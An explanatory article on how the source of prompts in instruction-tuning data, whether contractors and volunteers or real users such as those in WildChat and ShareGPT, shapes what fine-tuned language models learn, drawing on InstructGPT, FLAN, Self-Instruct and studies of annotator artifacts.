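# Labeler-written and organic user prompts in instruction tuning: what each teaches a model

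## What are labeler-written and organic prompts, and what does fine-tuning take from them?

Instruction tuning is the further training of a language model on requests paired with good answers, so that the model does what people ask of it. The request is called the *prompt*, and the answer is called the *response*. Developers get prompts from people in two main ways. Contractors, employees or volunteers write *labeler-written prompts* to create training data. People type *organic prompts* while using a model for their own purposes, and a company or research group collects them afterwards.

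Instruction tuning starts from a *pretrained model*, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. Such a model contains a lot of knowledge but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Given a question, it may produce more questions, as if continuing a page of an exam. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three steps OpenAI used to turn its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows requests.

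In the first step, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), contractors known as labelers write a response to each prompt, and the model trains on reproducing it token by token. In the second, the model produces several responses to the same prompt, labelers rank them, and the researchers train a *reward model* to predict the rankings. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model answers another set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO shifts the model towards answers that score higher. Every step uses prompts (OpenAI used both its contractors' and its customers'), but only the first uses responses written by people.

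### What the loss counts

During SFT the prompt and the response form one sequence of tokens. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, who tuned models on a dozen public datasets, give the quantity that the training minimises:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i \, \log p_\theta(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1})$$

Here $w_i$ is the $i$-th of the sequence's $n$ tokens, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model with current weights $\theta$ assigns to that token given the tokens before it. The factor $m_i$, called the *mask*, is 1 for response tokens and 0 for prompt tokens, so the prompt tokens drop out of the sum.

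One illustrative prompt from Ouyang and colleagues is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". A pretrained model might give the word "enthusiasm" a low probability there, but this doesn't affect the loss, because the mask covers the prompt. Every token in the response adds to the loss, about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 if the probability was 0.01. In a conversation of several turns, the mask covers only the user's messages, so the model trains on every assistant reply given everything before it. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that the loss for Vicuna, an early open chatbot, was likewise computed only on the chatbot's side of the conversation.

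A line of algebra shows what each half of the data contributes. Write $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for its response; the unmasked terms for one pair add up to $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Suppose that the prompts come from a distribution $D$, and that whoever answers them, person or model, has habits that amount to a distribution $r(y \mid x)$. The average loss per example is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\, H\big(r(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(r(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big].$$

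The first term, the entropy of the responder's answers, does not depend on $\theta$, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's way of answering is from the responder's and is zero only when the two match. The model therefore learns to imitate the responses of $r$, while the prompt distribution $D$ weights the divergence for each prompt and so determines which situations the model practises and how often. If ChatGPT answers a contractor's questions, the model learns to sound like ChatGPT on the kind of thing contractors ask.

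This division is slightly oversimplified. A masked prompt still affects the weights because the model predicts the response from it. Training on misspelled, half-explained requests therefore gives a model practice at interpreting them, but not at writing them, which matters to anyone who wants a model to play the user. Longer responses also carry more weight, since the loss is a sum over response tokens. Wang and colleagues found that prompts in Flan V2, a collection of academic tasks, were on average more than eleven times as long as the responses, so the loss falls on about 8% of the text. In their copy of ShareGPT, a set of conversations with chatbots, it falls on more than 80%.

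The larger gap in the argument concerns prompts that $D$ leaves out. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit every prompt separately, the exact weights in $D$ would hardly matter as long as every prompt had some weight. Real training sets hold roughly a thousand to a million examples, so the model's behaviour on other prompts depends on how it generalises, which the formula does not describe. Models can generalise surprisingly far. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT followed requests about code, and sometimes requests in other languages, though both were very rare in its fine-tuning data. How much the source of the prompts matters is therefore an empirical question.

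In reinforcement learning, the model, rather than a separate responder, writes the answers, and the reward model grades them. The prompts are therefore the only text in that step that comes from outside the model.

### Between the contractor and the user

Some prompts clearly fit one of the two definitions. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes a labeler-written dataset, with instructions and answers by skilled human annotators. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) collected organic prompts by offering the public free access to ChatGPT through a website, on condition that visitors agreed to let the researchers record and release the conversations. Much of the data used for training falls between these two types.

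Volunteers are one such case. The prompts written for OpenAssistant, a crowdsourced project to build an open rival to ChatGPT, are labeler-written, even though its 13,500 or so contributors were unpaid and many presumably asked about things that interested them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes "create a prompt" as a task on a menu, with points, a leaderboard, and guidelines that asked for diverse and challenging inputs. The task was so popular that the organisers had to run a lottery to decide which prompts would get answers, so a person who needed the answer would have gone elsewhere. Of the 66,497 conversations, 52,159 consist of only an opening prompt still waiting in the lottery.

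In 2023 the software company Databricks had its employees write Dolly, a set of prompts with answers. Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023) describes the exercise as "gamified." The company's chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, conceded that close to 5,000 employees in 40 countries are a biased sample of humanity. Databricks says contributors wrote in eight categories, seven of them from the InstructGPT paper, after seeing examples of each, and were told not to use generative AI.

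Contractors wrote the prompts in No Robots, but the mix of tasks comes indirectly from real users. Hugging Face modelled the dataset on InstructGPT's data, and the category shares on its dataset card match, to within a tenth of a percentage point, those that Ouyang and colleagues published for prompts from OpenAI's customers (45.6% generation, 12.4% open questions, 11.2% brainstorming and so on), with "coding" in place of "other". No Robots therefore doesn't show which tasks contractors would think of on their own.

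Shared chats raise the opposite worry. Their prompts are organic, because the people who typed them wanted something from the model, but users also chose which conversations to publish. The ShareGPT browser extension, which two developers released in December 2022, let users turn a ChatGPT conversation into a public link (*New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links*, 2022). According to the card for *sharetrawl*, a collection that held 244,484 published conversations from nine platforms in September 2026, people share "what is interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". The same caution applies to *ShareChat*, in which Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gathered 142,808 such conversations in 95 languages. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) compared ShareChat with a newer release of WildChat, treating publishing a link and agreeing to be recorded as different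 routes into a dataset. It noted that contrasts between the two datasets also reflect differences in geography and model version.

Even conversations that nobody selected for publication come from a particular group of users. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) collected its conversations on a free site that attracted visitors with regular leaderboards and included Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models. Some of those visitors were surely testing models for fun. The researchers also found clusters of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted in bulk, in which case they would not really be organic.

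Two other kinds of prompt are neither labeler-written nor organic. The first kind comes from the hundreds of datasets that researchers built before chatbots, for tasks such as classification and question answering. Many early instruction-tuning sets are those tasks with an instruction attached. *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* lists several, including P3, which covers 177 English tasks with about eleven phrasings for each dataset. A person wrote each template, and a program filled it in thousands of times. The second kind, *model-written prompts*, comes from a language model that has seen a few examples. Self-Instruct generated 82,000 examples from 175 seed tasks this way, and Alpaca generated 52,000 in 2023 for less than $500. LIMA, a set of 1,000 training examples, draws mostly on question-and-answer sites, how-to pages and Reddit. Much of that text came from people with real questions,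 but they wrote to other people rather than to a model.

The literature uses "synthetic" and "organic" inconsistently. "Synthetic" usually means model-written, as it does for Kilcher and colleagues, but some authors also apply it to prompts that contractors wrote to order. Hugging Face warns that models trained on No Robots may score below "other synthetic datasets", which, read literally, classes ten thousand human-written prompts as synthetic, though this may just be loose phrasing. Singh, Vargus and colleagues (2024), in *Aya Dataset*, apply "organic" to prompts that volunteers wrote for a multilingual training set, because fluent speakers composed them from scratch. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Prompt Datasets*, a survey of 129 collections, file both Dolly and ShareGPT under "human-generated", which is true but hides the distinction between labeler-written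 and organic user prompts.

### The main open datasets

The table lists the seven collections that come up most often. Its figures come from each collection's own paper or card, except for ShareGPT, which has neither. The version of ShareGPT used to train Vicuna was never made public, and other researchers work from copies of different sizes, so the table takes ShareGPT's size from LMSYS and its languages from a count by Zhao and colleagues.

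| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses | Size | Languages | Year | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | 15,015 pairs | English | 2023 | Databricks |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers, with a few model-written messages | 161,443 messages in 66,497 conversation trees, 10,968 of them complete | 35 | 2023 | Kilcher and colleagues |
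| No Robots | Skilled annotators | Skilled annotators | 10,000 examples | English | 2023 | Hugging Face |
| Aya | Volunteers, some editing existing data | Volunteers, some editing existing data | 204,114 pairs | 65 | 2024 | Singh and colleagues |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who published a chat | ChatGPT | About 70,000 conversations | 41, over 90% English | 2022–23 | LMSYS |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a free chat and model-comparison site | 25 models, Vicuna most often | 1,000,000 conversations | 154 | 2023 | Zheng and colleagues |
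| WildChat | Users of a free ChatGPT service | GPT-3.5-Turbo (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) | 1,039,785 conversations | 68 | 2023–24 | Zhao and colleagues |

OpenAssistant's conversations form trees because several volunteers could reply to the same message, and each path from the opening prompt to a last reply is one conversation. Volunteers wrote 138,844 of Aya's pairs themselves, and another 43,641 are edited versions of those. The remaining 21,629, about a tenth of this "human-written" set, began as translated, templated or other existing data that a volunteer then corrected.

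The language counts in different rows are not directly comparable. Zheng and colleagues found 154 languages in their own dataset using an automatic detector, while Zhao and colleagues reported 65 for the same dataset. For WildChat, Zhao and colleagues counted only languages with more than 100 prompts, and a similar threshold probably explains most of the gap.

The figures for WildChat describe the 2024 paper. A later release, WildChat-4.8M, runs to July 2025.

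### Prompt source and response source move together

The second and third columns of the table show that people wrote nearly all the responses in the four datasets where people wrote prompts to order, while a model wrote every response in the three where users typed the prompts. This is because an organic prompt reaches the collector with a model's answer already attached, whereas an organisation that has hired or recruited people to write prompts may as well have them write the responses too.

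Comparing Dolly with ShareGPT, for example, changes both $D$ and $r$. If the model trained on ShareGPT does better, the users' prompts may have taught it more, or ChatGPT may have written longer and better answers than the software company's staff who wrote Dolly's. We can't tell from the scores how much each contributed. Separating the two effects requires testing the missing combinations, with a strong model answering labelers' prompts or people answering users' prompts, while keeping everything else fixed.

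The effect of the responses can outweigh that of the prompts. In 2023 Wang and colleagues tuned two copies of a 13-billion-parameter model on the same Alpaca prompts, one with answers from an older OpenAI model and the other with answers from GPT-4. The *win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred the tuned model's output to a fixed rival's, was 21.9% with the older model's answers and 63.1% with GPT-4's. Part of that difference reflects the judge's preferences, because the judge was also GPT-4, which is known to favor long answers.

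Zheng and colleagues noted in 2023 that their users' prompts were valuable on their own and that other models could regenerate the answers. This works well for the first message of a conversation. Later messages are harder because the user was reacting to the original model, such as by complaining about its mistake or asking it to continue, and the message may no longer make sense after a better answer. About 41% of WildChat's conversations have more than one turn. Labelers' prompts can also depend on who answers them. Databricks asked employees who answered colleagues' questions to choose only those they could reasonably expect to answer correctly, and to rephrase them before answering.

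## Why did InstructGPT begin with contractors' prompts and move to customers'?

OpenAI could not start from its customers' prompts, because few of them were instructions. The company sold access to GPT-3 through an API, an interface that let customers' software send text to the model and receive a continuation, so customers had learned to write openings for it to continue. Ouyang and colleagues needed direct requests to train a model to follow them, so they asked contractors to write the first ones. They then trained a model on these, released it, and collected the prompts people sent it.

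### How people wrote to GPT-3 and to InstructGPT

The paper's appendix lists sample prompts for each model. In one, a user who wants a simpler version of a text tells InstructGPT "Summarize this for a second-grade student" and pastes the text. A GPT-3 user who wants the same thing writes "My second grader asked me what this passage means", then the passage, then a line in which the user claims to have rephrased it in plain terms, ending in a colon. GPT-3 continues documents, so the user writes a document in which a simple summary comes next. A GPT-3 prompt for baby names consists of a heading, the names Alfred and Theo, and an empty third item, whereas an InstructGPT user asks directly for ten science fiction books to read next.

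The two sets of samples differ in degree, since the GPT-3 samples include the bare instruction "Name some rare gems" and the InstructGPT samples include half a sentence about a man who goes to the market every day. The researchers made up the InstructGPT samples to resemble real prompts, so the lists illustrate two styles but can't show how common each was.

An organic prompt depends on the model as well as on what the user needs. People wrote to GPT-3 in whatever form worked with it. Training on those prompts would have given the new model practice at responding to workarounds that it was supposed to make unnecessary.

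The same dependence complicates evaluation, since prompts written for InstructGPT put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated their comparison on prompts customers sent to GPT-3. The results hardly changed, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse.

### From contractors to the Playground

OpenAI asked its contractors for three kinds of prompt. For a *plain* prompt, the contractor made up any task, aiming for variety. For a *few-shot* prompt, the contractor wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" and a set of tweets marked "Positive" or "Negative". For a *user-based* prompt, the contractor started from a use that an applicant for API access had described. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first read a list of applications and turned them into vague, high-level tasks.

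User-based prompts fall between labeler-written and organic ones. Contractors wrote them after seeing only vague summaries of what prospective customers needed. They had to imagine the text those customers would have pasted in, such as a half-finished email or a badly formatted table.

The model trained on this material went into beta in January 2021, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced a year later that InstructGPT models had become the API's default. Customers could try the early model in the Playground, a web page for typing prompts, where a notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. Because consent was easier to get there, the researchers used only Playground prompts, leaving out those sent by customers' finished products, and did not train on live traffic until later.

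The researchers also dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, took at most about 200 from any one organisation, and filtered out personal information. These rules changed the prompt distribution by limiting the influence of heavy users, such as a developer who tested one template a thousand times. The reward model's training prompts average 5.35 per customer, which implies roughly 5,000 customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted users from a waitlist that began with its own employees, so the group leaned towards people the company already knew.

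### Counting the prompts

Ouyang and colleagues give these numbers of training prompts for the three steps:

| Training step | Labeler-written prompts | Customers' prompts | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% |

The later steps relied more on customers' prompts, partly because contractors wrote theirs at the start of the project, before the first model had any users. Cost probably mattered too. Labelers had to write a response, or *demonstration*, for every SFT prompt, but they only had to rank existing answers for the reward model, and reinforcement learning needed no human labels. The model generated 256,000 answers in that last step, about eight per prompt.

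In its announcement, OpenAI described the first step's demonstrations as answers to prompts that customers had submitted, without mentioning that contractors had written 89% of the prompts.

But that 89% overstates how many tasks the contractors thought of. The researchers turned each few-shot instruction with $K$ worked examples into $K$ training prompts. Each prompt shows $K-1$ of the examples with their answers and leaves the model to answer the remaining one. An instruction with six example tweets therefore counts as six prompts in the dataset, though the contractor thought of only one task.

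This may be why Ouyang and colleagues write of "a small number of labeler-written prompts" in the NeurIPS version of their paper. The reported counts, taken at face value, make labeler-written prompts 23% of the training prompts across the three steps, which isn't a small number. The paper doesn't report how many distinct instructions contractors wrote, so an outsider can't correct the 89%.

### What came with the customers' prompts

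The few-shot format probably also accounts for much of the difference in length between contractors' and customers' prompts. In the SFT data, contractors' prompts averaged 437 tokens and customers' 153, with medians of 324 and 67. The demonstrations were shorter for contractors' prompts, averaging 38 tokens compared with 88 for customers', with medians of 18 and 39. A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples and often calls for a one-word answer, so a dataset with many of them would have long prompts and short demonstrations. A quarter of the contractors' prompts were 42 tokens or shorter, and those without solved examples may not have been much longer than a typical customer's prompt.

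OpenAI's labelers wrote the demonstrations for both their own prompts and customers' prompts, so the answers differ in length mainly because the prompts asked for different things. Customers' prompts made up 11% of the prompts in the SFT data but accounted for about 22% of the demonstration text, which the model learns to imitate, so they had more weight in training than their number suggests.

Labelers also marked prompts for content. They flagged 0.9% of the SFT training prompts as sensitive, against 6.9% of the reward model's, and 5.1% as ambiguous, against 7.9%. Both sets mix the two sources, so these figures understate the difference between contractors and customers. A rough correction assumes that each source has the same rate in both sets. If $s_L$ is the percentage of labelers' prompts that are sensitive and $s_C$ the percentage of customers', then

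$$0.888\,s_L + 0.112\,s_C = 0.9, \qquad 0.199\,s_L + 0.801\,s_C = 6.9.$$

The solution is about 8.6% for customers and slightly below zero for contractors. A rate can't be negative, so the assumption can't be exactly right, and OpenAI also changed its annotation questions during the project. Still, the contractors' true rate was probably very low. The same calculation for ambiguity gives about 8.7% for customers and 4.6% for contractors.

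The contractors could recognise sensitive material, since OpenAI had hired them partly on a test of that skill, but they apparently didn't bring it up when asked to invent tasks. Some other properties differed little between the two sets. For example, 25.6% of the SFT prompts and 26.3% of the reward model prompts had explicit constraints unrelated to safety, such as a limit on the number of paragraphs.

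Ambiguity was harder to resolve in customers' prompts than in contractors' own. A contractor who made up a task knew what a good answer would be, and for few-shot prompts had already written the answers. Labelers responding to a customer's prompt couldn't ask the customer what it meant or see the context in which the customer was working. Ouyang and colleagues told them to infer the intent as best they could and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. One of the paper's sample prompts consists only of the words "start with where", which seems too little for a labeler to infer the intent.

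Skipping also made the training data cleaner than the traffic it came from. Labelers marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of the test prompts, which came from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Labelers also ranked the outputs on those prompts, and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Both the training and the main results in the InstructGPT paper therefore relied on labelers' judgments of what customers wanted, with no ratings from customers.

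### The comparison with FLAN and T0

In 2022 the main alternative source of instruction data was academic datasets. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma et al., 2021) introduced FLAN, which combines 62 existing research datasets in twelve groups, such as translation and sentiment analysis. The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset to phrase its task as an instruction. Up to three reversed the task, for instance by asking the model to write a movie review instead of identifying the sentiment of one. For classification tasks, they also listed the permitted answers in the prompt. T0 is a similar collection with different datasets and a different style of instruction.

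Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, separately on FLAN and T0. FLAN had 1.2 million examples, and they cut T0 from 96 million to about a million to match. They used the reward model to choose the best checkpoint from each training run. Both chosen checkpoints had been trained on 896,000 examples, about 70 times the number of prompts in OpenAI's SFT set. Labelers nevertheless preferred InstructGPT's outputs on customers' prompts 78% of the time against the FLAN model and 79% against the T0 model, each plus or minus 4 points.

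Those figures include the effect of reinforcement learning, which the academic baselines did not get. The researchers also compared each model with a copy of GPT-3 that had only supervised fine-tuning on labelers' demonstrations. The FLAN model won 29.8% of those comparisons, the T0 model 26.8%, and InstructGPT 73.4%. So even without reinforcement learning, the model trained on OpenAI's data beat the academic models roughly seven times in ten, and the paper somewhat understates the gap when it calls them "slightly worse" than this baseline.

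This supervised comparison is often more useful than the headline one, but it is weak evidence for organic prompts, because labelers wrote 89% of the prompts used to train the model that beat FLAN and T0. It supports the claim that contractors' tasks and answers, with a small share of customers' prompts, prepared GPT-3 for customers better than a million academic examples did.

Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. First, academic researchers favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering, but these made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%. Second, they suspected that academic datasets contain too narrow a range of inputs, at least of the kinds that real users care about. In the conference version, they say more cautiously that the choice of tasks is "partly" responsible. The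 percentages describe OpenAI's customers at the time and may differ in later collections such as ShareGPT.

The task-share explanation is plausible. If the FLAN model had tied with InstructGPT on classification and question answering, InstructGPT would have needed to win about 84% of comparisons on everything else to reach 78% overall, which is not unreasonable. But the paper reports the preference only for all prompts together. If the FLAN model also lost badly on classification and question answering, which it was trained on extensively, then tasks missing from its training can't fully explain its loss.

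The responses give good reason to suspect that it did lose there. The answer to a FLAN classification prompt is just one of the listed options, while labelers wrote their demonstrations to be helpful to a person. Someone who asks whether a paper lacks citations may well prefer a sentence of explanation to "yes", and a model trained on bare labels hasn't learned to give one. The judges may also have preferred OpenAI's style of answer, since labelers from the same team wrote the demonstrations. OpenAI found that newly hired labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original ones did, which reduces this concern, but that check did not involve the FLAN and T0 models.

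### A partial test from Self-Instruct

Wang, Kordi and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison in *Self-Instruct* (December 2022). They fine-tuned GPT-3 by supervised training alone on several datasets of similar size: about 50,000 examples from T0's data, as many from Super-NaturalInstructions, another academic collection, and the 82,000 model-written examples described earlier. They then wrote 252 new instructions for uses such as email, social media and programming, and the people who wrote the instructions graded the answers.

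Academic training data was a clear disadvantage only on tasks that resembled a user's. On those tasks, the models trained on it did far worse than the one trained on model-written data. When answers with minor flaws counted as acceptable, that model came within five percentage points of an early deployed InstructGPT model, which Wang, Kordi and colleagues chose as the nearest match to their own supervised training. On a benchmark of academic tasks drawn from Super-NaturalInstructions, scored by overlap with reference answers, the model trained on other tasks from that collection got 49.5, InstructGPT 40.8, the one trained on model-written data 39.9, and the T0-trained model 37.9. Wang, Kordi and colleagues attributed the first model's lead to the similar style and format of the instructions it had trained on.

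These results support Ouyang and colleagues on one point, because none of the models compared was trained with reinforcement learning, so it cannot explain the gap between them. The results also make it unlikely that the academic data did worse because its answers were inaccurate. When one of the researchers checked 200 of the model-written examples, only 58% had a correct and acceptable response, yet training on the model-written data still worked better than training on the academic data. The range of tasks, or the form of the answers, evidently mattered more than whether every answer was right.

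The result makes organic prompts look less necessary. The researchers and their labmates wrote the seed tasks and GPT-3 generated the rest, so a model trained without customer data nearly matched one of OpenAI's. However, the test was easier for this model than OpenAI's would have been. Researchers, not customers, came up with its 252 instructions, so they probably lacked much of the ambiguity that OpenAI's labelers had to deal with. The graders also belonged to the team that had built the method.

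Prompts and responses changed together in most of these comparisons. In the one exception, Wang, Kordi and colleagues kept their model-written prompts and had a stronger InstructGPT model rewrite the answers, so the resulting improvement of about 10% measures the effect of the responses. They also noted that the role of data in InstructGPT remained poorly understood because OpenAI's user data was private.

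OpenAI could have run the opposite test by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-3 on the 1,430 customer prompts in the SFT set and another on 1,430 contractors' prompts, each from a different instruction. Labelers from the same team would have written all the responses. Ouyang and colleagues report no such test.

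## How do paid writers' prompts differ in form from users'?

Paid writers have guidelines to satisfy and will never use the answer, so their prompts tend to be complete and correctly spelled, and often resemble the examples in the guidelines. Users want the answer and put in only as much effort as seems necessary to get it, so they often type something short and revise it over several messages. The evidence on paid writers comes mostly from studies that predate chatbots, while the evidence on users comes from recent logs such as WildChat.

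### Asking without wanting the answer

In *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020), de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning argued that many datasets for training language interfaces had little *ecological validity*, a term from psychology for the degree to which a finding carries over to situations that occur naturally. Often this was because the people who wrote the questions were not the people who would use the product.

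One of De Vries and colleagues' examples is SQuAD, a 2016 question-answering dataset for which crowdworkers wrote questions about Wikipedia articles. The workers had the article in front of them, so they already knew the answers and could easily reuse its wording. De Vries and colleagues wrote only that it was unclear whether SQuAD's questions match those of people looking for the information. Natural Questions (2019) instead takes its questions from Google searches by people who hadn't found the article yet. De Vries and colleagues considered these questions much more valid, though each stands alone, whereas real searches often take several queries.

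The evidence is stronger for questions about photographs. VQA, which introduced a dataset of more than 750,000 such questions in 2015, cited helping visually impaired people as a use for the technology, but the questions came from sighted crowdworkers who were told to stump a smart robot. A later project, VizWiz, gathered questions from blind people about photos they had taken themselves. These questions were often conversational and sometimes incomplete, and 21% required reading text in the picture. Models built for VQA struggled with them, partly because many of the photos were too poor to answer the question from, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who was asking.

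Scripts and quotas also affect the wording. For MultiWOZ, a set of booking conversations, crowdworkers received a description of what to ask for, and one of them wrote "I need a place to dine at in the south that serves chinese". De Vries and colleagues suggest that most people would just say "Chinese restaurant". The script for a hotel booking even included an instruction to try two nights if three weren't available.

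For Spider, a dataset of questions about databases, 11 computer science students had to write 20 to 50 questions per database, covering a range of query types. Some of the questions read like literal translations of database code. Task categories like those Databricks gave its employees probably have a similar but milder effect, since the writer starts with a category and looks for a need that fits it.

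### What guidelines add and remove

Guidelines usually include a few examples, and writers copy them. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined 14 datasets, mostly for question answering, whose instructions contained about eight examples on average. For each dataset, they found the most common short word pattern in the examples and searched for it in the crowdworkers' questions. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the collected questions. In one dataset, Quoref, about 36% of the examples and 59% of the collected questions asked for a name in nearly the same words.

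Some of this overlap could come from the task itself, since a question about the duration of an event naturally starts with "how long". To check, Parmar and colleagues collected questions from ten graduate students for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. "How long" accounted for 68% of the duration questions with examples and 38% without. The name pattern accounted for 32% with examples and 8% without. The sample is small, but the differences are large, and the 38% is a rough estimate of how often the task alone leads people to write "how long".

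The copying also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of T5, a language model from 2019, only on questions that contained the dominant pattern. On the six datasets where they trained both sizes, the models scored lower on questions without the pattern, by an average of 8.6 points for the smaller model and 4.4 points for the larger one. Current models are far larger, so the gap may be smaller now, but a better model does not make the collected prompts more varied.

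Other rules keep errors and sentence fragments out of prompts. In its guidelines, the Aya project asked volunteers to write prompts with a clear instruction, in full sentences and without spelling or grammar mistakes. Other volunteers could edit whatever didn't meet these standards. Singh and colleagues report that approval rose somewhat with the combined length of the prompt and response (a correlation of 0.27).

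Such rules make sense for responses, which the model learns to reproduce. In prompts, the same rules remove the misspelled and half-finished requests that a deployed model has to interpret. Users also don't easily follow such rules. De Vries and colleagues cite a 1983 study of a simulated sales assistant in which people tended to write fragments even after the researcher told them to write standalone questions.

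### When a few people write most of the data

Datasets also reflect the habits of individual writers, because a small group often writes most of the examples. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) tested whether models learn those habits in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on three datasets that record who wrote each example.

Adding the writer's identity to each question raised the model's accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose from 82.9% to 84.5%. The gain on the third dataset, CommonsenseQA, could have been due to chance. The model could also recognise some writers from their text alone. It identified the writer who produced 24% of OpenBookQA with an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

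Geva and colleagues then tested the model on writers it hadn't trained on. For OpenBookQA they held out five groups of five writers each, and accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on random splits of the same size. The largest drop was measured on only about 44 questions, but accuracy fell substantially for every group.

To test whether some writers just asked harder questions, the researchers held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's questions into the training set. Accuracy on the remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the model had lacked exposure to the writer's language. Accuracy hardly changed on MNLI, which has about 400,000 examples by 380 people.

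It's less clear how much of this applies to instruction tuning. In all three datasets, the person who wrote the text also determined the right answer, so the writer's style could help reveal the answer. Dolly and No Robots could allow something similar, since people wrote both prompts and responses. But the tests used short questions with fixed answers and a model much smaller than today's.

Some instruction data still comes from very few writers. In 12 of Aya's languages, five or fewer volunteers wrote all the examples, and Zulu and Sindhi had one contributor each. Another contributor, who submitted 3,684 entries in three languages, misunderstood the format and wrote passages of text with their continuations instead of requests, much as GPT-3's early customers had prompted it.

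### How users word a request

Chat logs differ in how closely they reflect ordinary use. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) used WildChat rather than LMSYS-Chat-1M because WildChat's interface seemed more realistic than the LMSYS site's "gamified" comparison of models. Two 2026 studies of users' wording also use WildChat.

Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Show or Tell?*, split the wording of 211,414 opening requests into four parts: the task, the context (including any text to work on), a role for the model to play, and any remaining wording that frames the request, such as "could you please". These requests contained less framing, and less varied framing, than requests people wrote to one another on Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. The difference remained after the researchers excluded bare commands such as "Write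 an article about jogging".

This shows that people write to a chatbot differently than to another person, but it doesn't distinguish users from contractors, who also write bare commands. A clearer difference may be that users change with experience. Among people who kept using WildChat for more than two weeks, first conversations mostly opened with one or two bare requests, while twentieth conversations more often included context. So a log of mostly new users will look different from a log of regular users, even if both groups want the same things.

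The same researchers followed individual users over time in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026). The number of tasks a person brought kept rising steadily, but the number of ways they asked levelled off after about five conversations. The fitted curves imply that after twenty conversations, an average regular user has brought about 14 kinds of task and phrased them in three or four ways.

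Users also tended to reuse wording from their early conversations. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five conversations used it about 11.5 times as often afterwards as people who hadn't, and the ratio ranged from 5.7 to 49.4 across the 13 words and phrases in the study. Early experience could form habits, or people who were already polite could simply stay that way. Zhu and colleagues tried to account for differences between users statistically and still found a strong association, but they acknowledge that they can't establish cause from the logs.

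A single user is therefore repetitive, perhaps as repetitive as a single contractor. But users did not converge on a common style as they gained experience, and a log contains many more users for its size than a paid dataset contains writers. *Show or Tell?* has an average of about 11 requests per user, while OpenBookQA has about 65 questions per writer and MNLI has more than 1,000 examples per writer.

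### What users leave out, misspell and paste

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that identifies *underspecification*, leaving out details a listener would need, as common in human language. How common it is in prompts depends heavily on the definition. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o classify a sample of 3,580 queries, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o labelled 18.3% as missing essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?", and 1.9% as ambiguous.

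Malaviya and colleagues asked three models whether each query needed more context, and all three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53%. This broader test also includes questions that a model can answer as they stand but could answer better with information about the person asking, such as whether coffee is good for you, which depends on your health. The researchers report both rates for all the queries together, including 1,080 from other test sets, so neither rate is purely for organic prompts.

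Labeler-written prompts can also omit needed details. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (2024) found that underspecification was common in a sample of 600 opening messages from OpenAssistant. One asks for parking near 72nd Street without naming the city. The paper treats the messages as coming from real users, but volunteers wrote them to build a dataset. OpenAI's annotations also suggest that the two kinds of prompt differ in degree, implying that customers' prompts were ambiguous nearly twice as often as contractors'.

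Spelling mistakes are harder to quantify, and none of these studies reports a rate, but examples are easy to find. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) quote a WildChat user who wanted "some promt for ask Ai to design to me wallpeper phone". This looks more like a learner's English than careless typing, and a useful count would have to separate the two.

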